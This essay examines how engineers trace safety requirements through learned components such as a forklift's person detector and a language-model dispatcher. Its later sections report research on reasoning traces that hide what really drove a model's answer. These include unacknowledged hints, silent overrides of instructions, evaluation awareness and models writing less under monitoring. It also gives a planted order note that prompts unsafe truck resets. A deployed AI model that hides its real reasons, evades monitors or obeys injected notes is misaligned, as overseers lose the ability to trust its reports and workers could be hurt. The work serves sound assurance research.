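Cofer describes Level D as treating software as a "black box" and checking nothing related to unintended function. The same holds for handwritten code, so this is not strictly an objection to Dmitriev and colleagues. But programmers know at least roughly what they put in their code, and nobody has that knowledge of a network. Cofer suggests asking for a few extra items even at Level D, including the training data, the verification data and the conditions of use. This seems a reasonable requirement in exchange for the exemption.

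The argument does not hold above Level D, because higher levels require the links and coverage checks that Level D waives. Dmitriev and colleagues show this with three uses of the same network. Reading signs to the pilot is Level D, braking the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign is Level C, and steering an aircraft without a pilot is Level B or A. With the same weights, the network complies in the first use but not in the second.

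Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues later attempted Level C in *Runway Sign Classifier*. They added a second network with a different design, which a different person developed using images from another simulator, and a monitor that marks the output invalid when the two networks disagree. Of the 23 extra objectives they analysed, they met 14 directly and covered 4 by testing the networks. For the other 5, which include statement coverage and tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones, they relied on the two-network architecture.

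So the links are still missing at Level C, and the case rests on one network catching the other's mistakes. That works only if they make different mistakes, but both might miss a person half hidden by a tarpaulin. If only one network detects the "do not enter" sign, the monitor withholds the warning, whereas a forklift would have to brake if its networks disagreed. Regulators may not accept the approach either. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, does not lower a network's level merely because it is part of a larger system.

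For the highest level, some researchers have abandoned the chain. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored report, bases its safety argument for a hypothetical Level A network on three properties: intent, correctness and innocuity. Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond its intended behaviour has no unacceptable effect on safety. It replaces the backward links, but developers still have to find evidence for it.

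### What language models make worse

The person detector is a fixed function that gives essentially the same answer whenever it receives the same image, but a language-model agent may respond differently to the same input. Suppose the model dispatching the forklifts gets a new tool, `reset_truck`, so that nobody has to walk across the warehouse after a safety stop. The model can then restart a stopped truck, as `resume_after_10s` did, but the code contains no such function for a reviewer to find.

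The team might write "never reset a truck while anyone is near it" in the model's prompt, its standing instructions, and link the sentence to R4. Anyone can read that sentence, unlike a weight, but the link shows only that somebody asked for the behaviour, not that the software implements it. The truck's processor executes `hold_stop` exactly as written, whereas the model's output also depends on the rest of its input, which might include a message that an order is late.

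Some of that input arrives after the review. If the agent looks up notes in the order system, an old entry saying "aisle 4 clear, resume all trucks" could prompt a reset. Anyone who can write to the order system can then change the truck's behaviour without going through its software change procedure. Dmitriev and colleagues limit their Level D argument to networks that stop learning before they enter service. A language model with fixed weights meets that condition, yet its behaviour can change from day to day with the text it retrieves.

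Most language models also choose each word partly at random, which is called sampling. If a model wrongly resets a truck once in 100 attempts, it has about a 90% chance of passing a test that repeats the situation ten times. Developers can make the model always choose the most likely word, which makes repeated tests more consistent, but those tests don't show how the model reacts to a differently worded message.

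Tools add to the behaviour that a team would have to specify. The detector can only report people and distances, but an agent with access to a command line can combine commands in sequences that nobody thought to forbid. If the model runs on its supplier's computers, the supplier may also update it, so that last month's tests were run on a different version. IEC 61508 calls for developers to be able to rebuild earlier versions, but they can't rebuild a version that the supplier has withdrawn. A team can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy of the weights.

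### Can interpretability supply the missing links?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, contrasts it with behavioural methods, which use only inputs and outputs. If researchers could identify what the parts of a network do, trace links could end at those parts. Borg and his colleagues raised this option in the 2017 collection by Antoniol and colleagues, and also suggested ending the links at a conventional "safety cage" around the network.

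Links would have to run forward, from a requirement to the parts of the network that fulfil it, and backward, from a part to its purpose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists both tasks, finding the components for a given role and finding the role of a given component, as unsolved.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that tries to link the neurons in an image network to concepts. SemanticLens collects the image patches that activate each neuron most strongly and uses another network, such as CLIP, to match those patches to words. An engineer could search a forklift's detector for neurons that respond to "person" or "yellow vest" and estimate how much each contributed to a decision. The tool also sorts the concepts the network has learned into valid, spurious and unexpected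 ones. The unexpected group is the closest thing yet to a list of orphans, which are parts of a system that can't be traced to any requirement.

However, the labels come from another learned model, CLIP, so an assessor would have to trust CLIP before trusting them as trace links. Dreyer and colleagues also note that a single neuron can respond to several concepts, so one label may leave out the behaviour that matters.

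The work closest to certification is *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a network to locate four points on a runway from a photograph. The network divides the image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. The researchers approximated each description as a combination of a few recurring patterns, which they call atoms, from a set of 512.

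They classed an atom as "content" if it behaved the same way across images from two simulators and two satellite sources, and otherwise as "style", such as haze or colour. The network's final step, which they kept too small to hide much computation, gave almost all its weight to content atoms. They also built a check that uses 34 of the atoms to flag images in which the network detects too little of what it needs. On an artificial dataset, the check scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

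This is evidence about how a network reaches its answers, and a similar analysis might reveal a forklift detector that relied on yellow vests. But the vests would have to vary between the sets of images, or the method would class them as content. Valentin and colleagues describe their test as a necessary condition and say that a deep network still can't be fully explained. The atoms only approximate the network's internal descriptions, and whatever they leave out has no label that a reviewer could trace to a requirement.

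## Can links to data, training and operating conditions replace links to code?

A team that can't link a requirement to individual weights can still link it to whatever produced them. Under DO-178C, a programmer writes source code from the low-level requirements and the architecture. Aravantinos and Diehl identified three equivalent inputs for a neural network: the training data, the network's design (its layers and how they connect) and the "learning configuration", their term for every other setting that affects training. These are the only inputs the training software needs to produce the weights, so they are the items to link to requirements.

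European aviation regulators have built similar ideas into a process called learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's definition, which covers planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and cope with inputs not in its training data. The forklift's person detector can go through the same steps.

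### Learning assurance, step by step

The team first decides where the learned component begins and ends. Aviation engineers call this component a machine learning constituent, and it includes both the model and the processing around it. For the forklift, it includes the code that shrinks each camera image for the network, because a mistake in that code, like a bad weight in the network, can cause the system to miss a person.

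R1 allowed no exceptions, so the component then needs a new requirement that it can meet. Suppose the team writes M1, which requires the component to find a person between 0.5 m and 6 m away in at least 99% of images, in every part of the operational design domain (ODD). A real truck would need a much stricter figure, but 99% keeps the arithmetic short.

The ODD states the conditions in which the component is meant to work. EASA pairs it with a broader operational domain for the whole system. The truck's operational domain might be indoor aisles with a dry, level floor. The detector's ODD has to describe what affects an image, such as the light level, dirt on the lens and whether people are standing, kneeling or half hidden. A wet floor affects the brakes but hardly affects the detector, and low sun through a loading door affects only the detector. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based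 Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies tracing from the operational domain to the ODD to the network as a key remaining challenge, and notes that EASA sets the objectives without prescribing tools or methods.

The next step is to set requirements for the data. If M1 said only "find people in a warehouse", every image would trace to it, and the link wouldn't justify including any particular image. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore put a "domain coverage model" between the requirement and the data. The model divides the conditions into parts and links each image to one of them. The division is too coarse if most images fall into a single part, and too fine if many parts have hardly any images. Defining the parts also reveals misunderstandings, such as whether somebody standing on a pallet counts as being in the truck's path.

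EASA wants data to be both complete and representative. Two hundred photographs of one colleague kneeling in the same aisle would cover the "kneeling" part, but they wouldn't represent the people a truck will encounter. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes a promising metric that estimates how densely the data fill each region of the ODD and identifies the sparse ones. But the paper finds no comprehensive process in the literature that satisfies both demands.

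The team divides the data into three sets. The network learns from the training set, while engineers compare designs on the validation set and save the test set for the end. They should divide by scene instead of by image. A camera that takes 20 pictures a second can photograph the same person 20 times in that second. If half of those pictures go into training and half into testing, the test mostly measures how well the network remembers its training pictures.

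Each training run needs a record of the dataset version, the network's design and the learning configuration, including the random seeds and the software and hardware versions. Aravantinos and Diehl note that engineers easily lose track of which dataset produced which weights. They would also link each new version to the one it replaced and to the scores that justified the change, because engineers find good designs by trial and error. The scores should reflect the hazard, because a detector that mistakes a person for a pallet can kill someone, while the opposite mistake wastes time. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could cheat by submitting only the final version and presenting it as the first attempt.

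The team then freezes one version. Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers and convert it to run on a small one, often storing each weight with fewer digits. EASA expects them to document the conversion and show that it hasn't degraded the model's behaviour. The forklift team could run all 1,000 test images through both versions and compare the reported distances. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, checking the software and hardware items separately can't establish this match, so engineers have to assess it after integrating the model into the larger system.

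### How the W-shaped process fits in

Engineers often draw a project as a V. The left side runs down from system requirements through design to code, and the right side runs up from tests of the parts to tests of the whole, with each level checked against the one opposite. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, a March 2020 report by EASA and Daedalean, a company developing neural networks for aircraft, introduced a W-shaped process that adds a second V for learning assurance.

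For the forklift's detector, the W goes like this:

1. Down: from M1 to the ODD, the data requirements and training.
2. Up: tests of the trained model against M1, still on the development computer.
3. Down again: conversion of the model and conventional software to run it on the truck.
4. Up again: tests on the truck's own processor, then in the whole braking system.

The truck's other software follows an ordinary V in parallel. `check_distance` and the detector are tested together at T1, when the real truck has to stop for a dummy. A diagram in *EASA's MLEAP Final Report* lays the W over both this conventional cycle and the safety assessment, so a poor result in training can still lead engineers to revisit the hazards.

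*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) cites critics who accept the general process but think some of EASA's objectives can be verified only by experiment and others can't be verified at all.

### ED-324, a standard still in draft

EUROCAE and SAE International are turning this process into a standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standard adds a layer between the system and its software, where developers manage the data and design and verify the model. DO-178C still applies to the software that runs the model.

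*SAE International and EUROCAE's ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides on the seventh draft, describes a first issue of the standard that covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples and don't change in service. Developers can't use it for components that the hazard assessment places above DAL C. The committee says this limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. Level C is still a meaningful step beyond the Level D exemption.

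ED-324's publication date keeps slipping. The August 2025 slides gave a target of June 2026, after a first SAE ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. *EUROCAE's Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026. In late October, *EUROCAE's WG-114* page listed ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026. EASA already refers to the 2025 draft in its proposed rules on AI, but the FAA has reservations about the draft's emphasis on process.

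Many learned agents would fall outside the first issue, even at Level D, because they learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and have no labelled example for each action. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue, and EUROCAE expects a separate report on the gaps in mid-2027.

### AMLAS: arguing from the evidence

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), at the University of York, developed another method, AMLAS. It combines a process for generating evidence during development with safety case patterns, which are templates for the argument that the evidence supports. A developer following ED-324 works through objectives that depend on the component's level, while one following AMLAS also has to explain why the results show that the component is safe.

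For the forklift, part of the argument might be that the detector is safe enough for kneeling people because M1 sets a sufficient detection rate, the training and test images resemble the kneeling people in this warehouse, and the frozen model met that rate on test images not used to develop it. An assessor can challenge each of these claims separately. For example, the second claim fails if all the kneeling people in the photographs were staff posing for the camera, even if the test score is high.

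The two approaches are compatible, and the committee behind ED-324 drew on AMLAS. Paul and colleagues similarly use arguments to connect the accuracy, robustness and data of their hypothetical Level A runway network to the hazards in the safety assessment. An argument makes a weak assumption easier to find, but finding it still depends on the assessor.

### The operating domain as a proxy

EASA (2026) has gone further in Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, a draft released for comment in June that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that act without a human present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, reports that EASA calls the operational domain and the ODD a "proxy" for traceability. The developer of a learned component would show that an output occurred within the declared and tested conditions, instead of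 showing which rule produced it, as a developer of conventional software can.

In a September conference paper, EASA (2026) reasons along similar lines, though it doesn't use the word "proxy". It accepts that passing requirements down from level to level may not fully describe a learned component's behaviour, and asks for evidence that the system works safely "within its declared operational domain". The essay is the source for the stronger claim that the domain stands in for traceability.

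A declared domain is useful because engineers can check parts of it while the truck is running. If the light drops below the stated minimum, the truck can stop. But an output can still be wrong inside the domain. For example, the truck could drive at somebody kneeling in a well-lit aisle while operating under the declared conditions.

The domain also includes only what somebody thought to list. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) present what they call a first rigorous characterisation of ODDs. This should help teams define a domain more precisely, but it won't help if they never considered a condition such as yellow vests.

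### The forklift table, rebuilt

Several rows can now replace the broken row in the forklift's table. Every row below with an ODD entry traces up to M1, then to R1, and then to the hazard of hitting a person. The model comes from training run 41, and the test is still T6, in which the model detected 994 people in 1,000 photographs. The figures are invented.

| Part of the ODD | Training images | Model | People found in T6 |
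|---|---|---|---|
| Standing or walking, good light | 18,000 | Run 41 | 800 of 800 |
| Standing or walking, dim light | 3,000 | Run 41 | 100 of 100 |
| Kneeling or bending | 200 | Run 41 | 44 of 50 |
| Half hidden by a pallet | 900 | Run 41 | 50 of 50 |
| On a ladder | – | Run 41 | – |
| – | 600, taken in the outdoor yard | Run 41 | – |

Matching tests to requirements works better than before. The detector scored 99.4% overall, which looked like a pass, but it found only 88% of the kneeling people, so it fails M1. The cause may be that the training data had only 200 images of people kneeling, as the table shows.

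The forward check, from requirements to implementation, partly works. It immediately shows that nobody collected images of people on ladders. But in conventional code, a reviewer who follows the link finds a function and can read what it does. Here the reviewer finds 18,000 photographs, which show what the team tried to teach the network but not what it learned.

The links also give mixed results for change analysis. If the team discovers that a contractor mislabelled a batch of images, it can use the training records to identify every model version trained on them. If staff start wearing grey uniforms, the links show which images to replace and which tests to revise. But retraining can change any of the weights, so a network that gets better at finding people in grey might get worse at finding people in dim light. The team therefore has to repeat all of T6, whereas after the change of floor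 it could leave the scanner watchdog alone.

Replacing links to code weakens the backward check most. The check can still find orphan data. For example, the yard photographs trace to no part of the ODD, so the team must remove them or explain why an indoor truck needs them. But the check can't find orphan behaviour, because the network could have learned to look for yellow vests even if every image in the table has a good reason to be there.

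### Do good records mean a good detector?

SAFECOMP 2019, a computer safety conference, rejected Aravantinos and Diehl's paper, and they published the anonymous reviews in an appendix. One reviewer wrote that linking requirements to training data through the domain model "does not give any confidence" that the network will meet its requirements. The same reviewer praised the links between successive versions and their scores, which at least record a test result.

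The objection is right that links to data don't prove the network is correct. A comment saying "R1" above a function doesn't prove that the function is correct either, but it leads a reviewer to code they can check against requirement R1. A folder of images gives them nothing to check in that way. Confidence that the network meets R1 has to come from statistical or mathematical evidence about the trained network itself.

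#### Statistical bounds

EASA asks for quantified bounds on how well a model generalises to inputs it hasn't seen. The simplest bound comes from counting misses on a test set. With 6 misses in 1,000 independent test images, the team can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 1.2%, provided that the truck meets people under the same mix of conditions as in the test images.

M1 applies to each part of the ODD separately, and there the numbers are much weaker. If a test of *n* independent images has no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is roughly 3/*n*:

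- 800 images in good light: below about 0.4%
- 100 in dim light: below about 3%
- 50 of half-hidden people: below about 6%

To support M1's limit of 1%, the team needs about 300 images without a miss in each part of the ODD. The two rows that looked perfect therefore don't yet provide enough evidence. Dividing the ODD more finely makes the links more informative but leaves fewer test images in each part.

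Real safety targets are far stricter. For a SIL 2 function in continuous use, IEC 61508 sets a target of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If a truck encounters a person in its path ten times an hour, the detector must fail in fewer than one encounter in 10 million. Showing that by testing alone would take about 30 million encounters without a failure.

The truck takes many pictures as it approaches a person and needs to detect them in only one, but misses in successive pictures aren't independent. The pictures show the same person in the same pose and light, so a network that misses somebody kneeling in one picture will probably miss them in the next. A developer therefore couldn't rely on the calculation that five misses in a row would happen about once in 130 billion encounters, which assumes each picture has an independent 0.6% chance of a miss.

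#### A property proved in numbers

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range without testing any of them. The committee behind ED-324 has considered such proofs, and *EUROCAE's AI in Aviation* (2025) series includes an episode on formal methods in the draft. The idea is easiest to see in a network small enough to check by hand.

Suppose the forklift team trains a tiny network to set the distance at which the truck brakes, because a loaded truck stops more slowly. Its inputs are the speed in m/s and the load, from 0 for empty to 1 for full. It has two neurons, A and B, with invented weights:

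- A = 2 × speed − 1, or zero if that is negative
- B = 1 − load, or zero if that is negative
- trigger distance in metres = 1.2 × A − 0.3 × B + 0.4

The team wants to prove that the trigger distance is never below 3.1 m at speeds from 1.8 to 2 m/s, whatever the load. Over that range, A lies between 2.6 and 3, and B between 0 and 1. The trigger distance is shortest when A is as small and B as large as possible:

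1.2 × 2.6 − 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 = 3.22 m

The property therefore holds for every speed and load in the range, including those nobody would have tested. However, the proof applies only to these exact weights. If rounding causes the truck's processor to store 1.2 as 1.15, the shortest distance falls to 3.09 m and the requirement fails. This is a good reason to require that the deployed model match the trained one.

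In larger networks, the same method passes ranges through one layer after another. The ranges tend to grow too wide, because the calculation combines worst cases that can't occur together. Tools can tighten the result by dividing the input ranges into smaller pieces, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly.

Engineers have no definition of a person to prove the detector against, so they can only try to prove something narrower, such as that its answer for one photograph won't change if every pixel gets slightly lighter or darker. That proof is useful, but it doesn't cover other photographs. Proof suits networks whose requirement is a relation between a few numbers, like the braking example or the aircraft collision-avoidance network analysed with Marabou. For cameras, most of the evidence will have to be statistical.

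### When the training records belong to somebody else

All this assumes that the team trained the network. But the language model that dispatches the trucks probably came from a supplier, and the forklift team can't see what text it was trained on, how the supplier filtered that text or how many versions the supplier discarded. Suppliers have reasons to withhold this information. Aravantinos and Diehl recognised that records of trial and error might reveal a company's production secrets.

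Opening the records would not make every training step traceable. Aravantinos and Diehl also considered networks that developers first train for something else and then adapt. The earlier steps have no connection to the final task, so they aren't traceable to its requirements. A language model, for example, learns from a huge range of text before developers adapt it to a forklift task. Even with a complete list of that text, the team couldn't say which requirement a particular web page served.

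The missing records also weaken the tests. The statistical bounds assume that the model hasn't seen the test cases, which the team can't check without those records. If the team takes its dispatch problems from a public collection, the model may have already learned the answers. The team should write new problems, preferably based on its own warehouse's orders, and keep them private.

The team can still write requirements for the dispatcher, record its own instructions and any data it used to adapt the model, and link each requirement to tests. If it has its own copy of the weights, it can freeze the version and repeat those tests later. But it loses the links that show where the behaviour came from.

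The ODD is also hard to define, because the dispatcher's inputs are text. A light sensor can show when an aisle is too dark for the detector, but no comparable measurement identifies an order note with an unusual meaning. The team can restrict the inputs to fixed fields such as pallet number, aisle and deadline, which makes the domain much easier to define but removes much of the reason for using a language model.

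When the supplier releases a new version, the team must decide how much of its evidence it can keep. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes linking each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that developers can see which claims an update affects. An update that keeps to the component's agreed interface contract may need only local checks. For a language model, that contract would have to cover much more than message format. The new dispatcher might send commands in the same format but choose different trucks, so the team would have to repeat its behavioural tests after every update.

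Missing development records are a familiar problem with ordinary bought-in software. In early 2025, EUROCAE consulted on a supplement to DO-178C for commercial and open-source components. A team can at least read open-source code, unlike a language model's weights.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's draft leaves some room for off-the-shelf language models, with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of performance. Those priorities seem right, because performance on the task is most of what a buyer can examine. But test results provide only limited assurance. If the dispatcher handles 3,000 new and varied test situations without one unsafe command, the team can be 95% confident that the rate of unsafe commands is below about 0.1%. At 200 dispatches a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean an average of one unsafe command every five days.

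## Can an agent's reasoning trace serve as traceability evidence?

Even if a supplier keeps its training records private, most current language models produce another record as they work. They write text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer or act. Because the trace is in ordinary language, it might give the forklift team a readable connection between an action and a requirement, which neither weights nor training data can provide.

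This applies only to the dispatcher, because the person detector turns an image into a distance without writing anything. Suppose the dispatcher's prompt contains the rule "R4: never reset a truck while anyone is near it". Truck 7 makes a safety stop in aisle 4, and the model writes:

> Truck 7 has stopped in aisle 4. A picker's badge is 2 m from the truck. Under R4 I must never reset a truck while anyone is near it, so I will leave truck 7 stopped and send truck 9 for the pallet.

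The model has cited the right rule, and leaving the truck where it is was the right action.

### What a readable trace offers

An assessor can read this text without knowing anything about neural networks. It includes the number R4, as a programmer's comment above `hold_stop` would, along with the facts of the specific case, which a comment can't include. A team could also search a year of traces for every safety stop that isn't followed by a mention of R4.

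A reasoning trace may be most useful for investigating an incident. If the dispatcher had reset the truck and injured the picker, a tool log would show the reset command but not the reason for it. The trace might show that the model had relied on an old note saying the aisle was clear. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses 25 expert interviews to examine three parts of AI oversight: auditing, monitoring and incident investigation.

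There is also evidence that reading a model's reasoning catches problems that other checks miss. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers invest in this monitoring alongside existing safety methods, but they warn that it misses some misbehaviour and that later changes to how developers build models could weaken it.

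### How it differs from a trace link

A trace link exists before the truck moves, but the dispatcher generates its reasoning only when it runs. The link from R4 to `hold_stop` covers every safety stop because the same code runs each time, while the text above covers only one stop on one day. Someone other than the programmer also reviews a trace link, whereas the dispatcher generates its own reasoning trace even though it is the item under assessment.

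A team can partly make up for the timing by collecting traces in trials before the trucks enter service. For those traces to do the work of a link, they would have to pass four tests:

1. **Does the text reflect what caused the action?** The text has to lead to the real cause, as a link to `hold_stop` leads to the code that holds the brakes on.
2. **Is it complete?** The reviewer can read all of `hold_stop`. If the text leaves out something that affected the decision, the reviewer has no way to see it there.
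3. **Is it stable across runs?** One trace is evidence about the next safety stop only if the same situation leads to the same reasoning and the same action.
4. **Can someone else check it?** A reviewer has to be able to find an error in the text without relying on the model that wrote it.

### Six models grade machine hazards

The most direct evidence from functional safety comes from Innotec, a company in the TÜV Austria group. In *Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment*, Iyenghar (2025) asked six language models to determine the performance level a machine's safety function requires. Performance levels form a five-step scale, and the forklift's person detection needs level d.

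The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 bases the required performance level on whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether the person is exposed to the hazard seldom or often, and whether the person can avoid it or scarcely can. Each combination of answers leads to exactly one level. For example, serious injury, frequent exposure and an avoidable hazard give level d, which rises to e if people can scarcely avoid the hazard. The task suits a study of reasoning traces because a reviewer can check every step as well as the result.

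Iyenghar tested 100 hazards phrased in the standard's terms and another 100 that a safety engineer described in everyday language, running each combination of model and prompt five times. On the first set, models given step-by-step instructions but not the standard's rules scored from 40% (Claude Opus 4.1) to 99% (GPT-5 mini). When given the rules without step-by-step instructions, all six models scored at least 92%. Adding step-by-step instructions to the rules didn't improve the scores, and the step-by-step prompts took 2 to 10 times as long.

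The slowest model took about 70 s per hazard, and the forklift would travel 140 m in that time. This delay alone rules out a written trace for the braking function.

The appendix reproduces some of the traces, and a few show how useful they can be. The correct level for one warehouse hazard is d. When Iyenghar gave the models the rules, some similar past cases and instructions to reason in steps, three of them answered e, writing that blind spots made the danger scarcely possible to avoid. Without the step-by-step instructions, the same three had answered d. Anyone who knows the standard can see which step went wrong. In other traces, models wrote that workers couldn't avoid a hazard because they didn't always wear protective equipment. That isn't a valid reason under the standard, because the question is about the hazard itself, not whether workers follow the rules.

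Two traces from o3-mini are more troubling. Both list a serious injury, short exposure and an avoidable hazard, which gives level c under the standard, but one ends in c and the other in d. Iyenghar's reference answer for the second hazard was d, so the study counts both as correct. An assessor who checked only the result would have accepted the second trace, even though its stated reasoning doesn't lead to d. The appendix condenses the traces, so an assessor would want to know whether the original text contained a step that the summary lacks.

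Iyenghar concludes that traces reflect "token continuation rather than genuine reasoning", but the study's data don't establish this. The study gives examples of faulty steps but not how often they occur, and the models it tested are more than a year old. It better supports its practical finding that the prompts producing the most explanation did not produce the most reliable answers.

### Does the text reflect what caused the action?

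Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it mentions the factors that actually determined the answer. They can't look up the true cause, so the usual experiment plants one:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark about what an expert thinks.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint influenced it.
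4. Check whether the trace mentions the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether two models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long and careful explanation isn't a sign of faithfulness. In the same study by Chen et al., models that had been rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

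Young repeated the main experiment on 12 open-weight models. Across 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs, a hint changed the answer 10,276 times. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by kind of hint, and models acknowledged only 53.9% of the hints that exploited their tendency to agree with people.

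An assessor therefore can't assume that a result for one model or one kind of influence applies to another. Even the best model in the study failed to mention the hint in a tenth of the cases where the hint had changed its answer. The percentages are also approximate, because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

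The same fault occurs without hints about exam questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that picked a television programme from a list and wrote that it had chosen the programme because it was a big hit. The model picked that programme in 30 of 30 runs when it was at the top of the list, but in 4 of 30 when the researchers moved it to the bottom. A dispatcher could similarly favour whichever truck is listed first and then write that that truck was the most suitable.

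#### The dispatcher's trace, checked

The team can test truck 7's trace by the same method. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be consistent with their own explanations, treats reasoning as faithful if behaviour follows the factors that the text presents as decisive. In the dispatcher's text, that factor is the picker standing 2 m from the truck. The team runs the original situation 50 times, then removes the picker, and then puts the picker back and makes the order late. The results are invented:

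| Situation | What the trace implies | Truck left stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Picker 2 m away, order due in an hour | Leave it stopped | 50 of 50 |
| Nobody in the aisle, order due in an hour | Reset it | 48 of 50 |
| Picker 2 m away, order 20 minutes late | Leave it stopped | 41 of 50 |

Removing the picker hardly changed what the dispatcher did, but making the order late did. The dispatcher had left truck 7 where it was mainly because nothing was urgent. With a late order, it reset a truck beside a person in 9 of 50 runs. In the original trace, the dispatcher cited the right rule and described the right action but gave the wrong reason.

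An assessor can conclude from the original trace alone that the text is consistent with R4 and with leaving the truck stopped. The assessor can also compare the trace with the dispatcher's recorded input to confirm that the model received the rule and the badge reading. This check is useful because a model can write about a reading it never received. The assessor cannot conclude that R4 determined the decision, that nothing else did, or that the dispatcher will act the same way at the next safety stop.

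The three rows in the table support a much stronger conclusion, but the evidence for it comes from the tests. The trace helped the team choose which factor to change first. Even a perfect 50 out of 50 with a late order would not have ruled out a failure rate of a few per cent, just as the detector's 50 images of half-hidden people could not.

### Is it complete?

Researchers can measure how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, though they can't list everything a trace leaves out. AISI did this with mathematics problems in tests it reported in December 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. The best model AISI had previously tested could solve only problems that take such a student about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time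 Horizon*, by an outside group, used a wider range of tasks and estimated roughly 8 minutes to an hour.

A person can decide in a few seconds whether a truck with somebody beside it should stay where it is, so a model with Astra's abilities could make that decision before writing anything. Its reasoning trace would then describe a decision it had already made. A model may not do this every time, but *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research that examined models' internal activity and found that some settled on an answer early and then kept producing reasoning text.

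Models can also omit particular content from their reasoning when told to. AISI found that recent models did this better than earlier ones, although they still had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models omit content in ordinary use, without such instructions.

A reader sometimes needs other documents to notice what a reasoning trace omits. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared three models on tasks in which they sometimes overrode their instructions without telling the user. When GPT-4o did this, its reasoning typically discussed how the document was organised and never mentioned the override. Claude Sonnet's reasoning looked responsible, but the model had replaced the task with a safety evaluation, which a reader could detect only by seeing the original instruction. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 81.3% of its traces in the most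 faithful category. A forklift team that keeps reasoning traces should therefore file each one with the exact prompt and data that the dispatcher received.

Many models write a long working text and then a short answer. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but in only about 28.6% of the answers. If the supplier hands over only the answers, the team loses most of those acknowledgements.

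### Is it stable across runs?

Iyenghar used the most repeatable settings the models' suppliers allowed, but accuracy still varied by 3 to 5% either way between runs on identical inputs. The wording of a hazard mattered more. Prompts without the rules scored up to 30 percentage points lower on the safety engineer's everyday descriptions than on the standard's phrasing. Adding the rules recovered most of the loss. This is another reason to restrict the dispatcher's inputs to fixed fields, and a reason to write out its rules in full.

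These figures describe the answers. The study didn't measure whether a model that gives the same answer twice also gives the same reasons, which an assessor would need to know before treating one trace as typical. Some variation would be harmless, since two traces can use different words and still apply R4 to the same facts.

Models may also write differently when somebody is watching. 凤凰网 reports that in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was watching them.

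Making a language model's reasoning trace official safety evidence could change what the model writes. Ordinary software doesn't have this problem, because `hold_stop` runs the same way whether or not anyone is watching. The team can reduce the risk by giving the dispatcher the same prompts and monitoring in trials as in service, so that it has few cues to tell them apart. This may not help if the model treats almost every run as a likely test.

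### Can someone else check it?

A person can check the five lines about truck 7 in a minute, but longer tasks can take far more time to check. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper by AISI researchers, describes an evaluation of AI agents that produced almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours to read it all.

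Evaluators therefore use other language models to summarise and label the text. Pilditch and colleagues warn that this leaves a lot to the evaluator's discretion, so two teams may reach different findings from the same run. To address this, their software links each label to the passage it came from so that a reviewer can spot-check it. For the forklift, the simplest remedy is to keep the dispatcher's decisions short.

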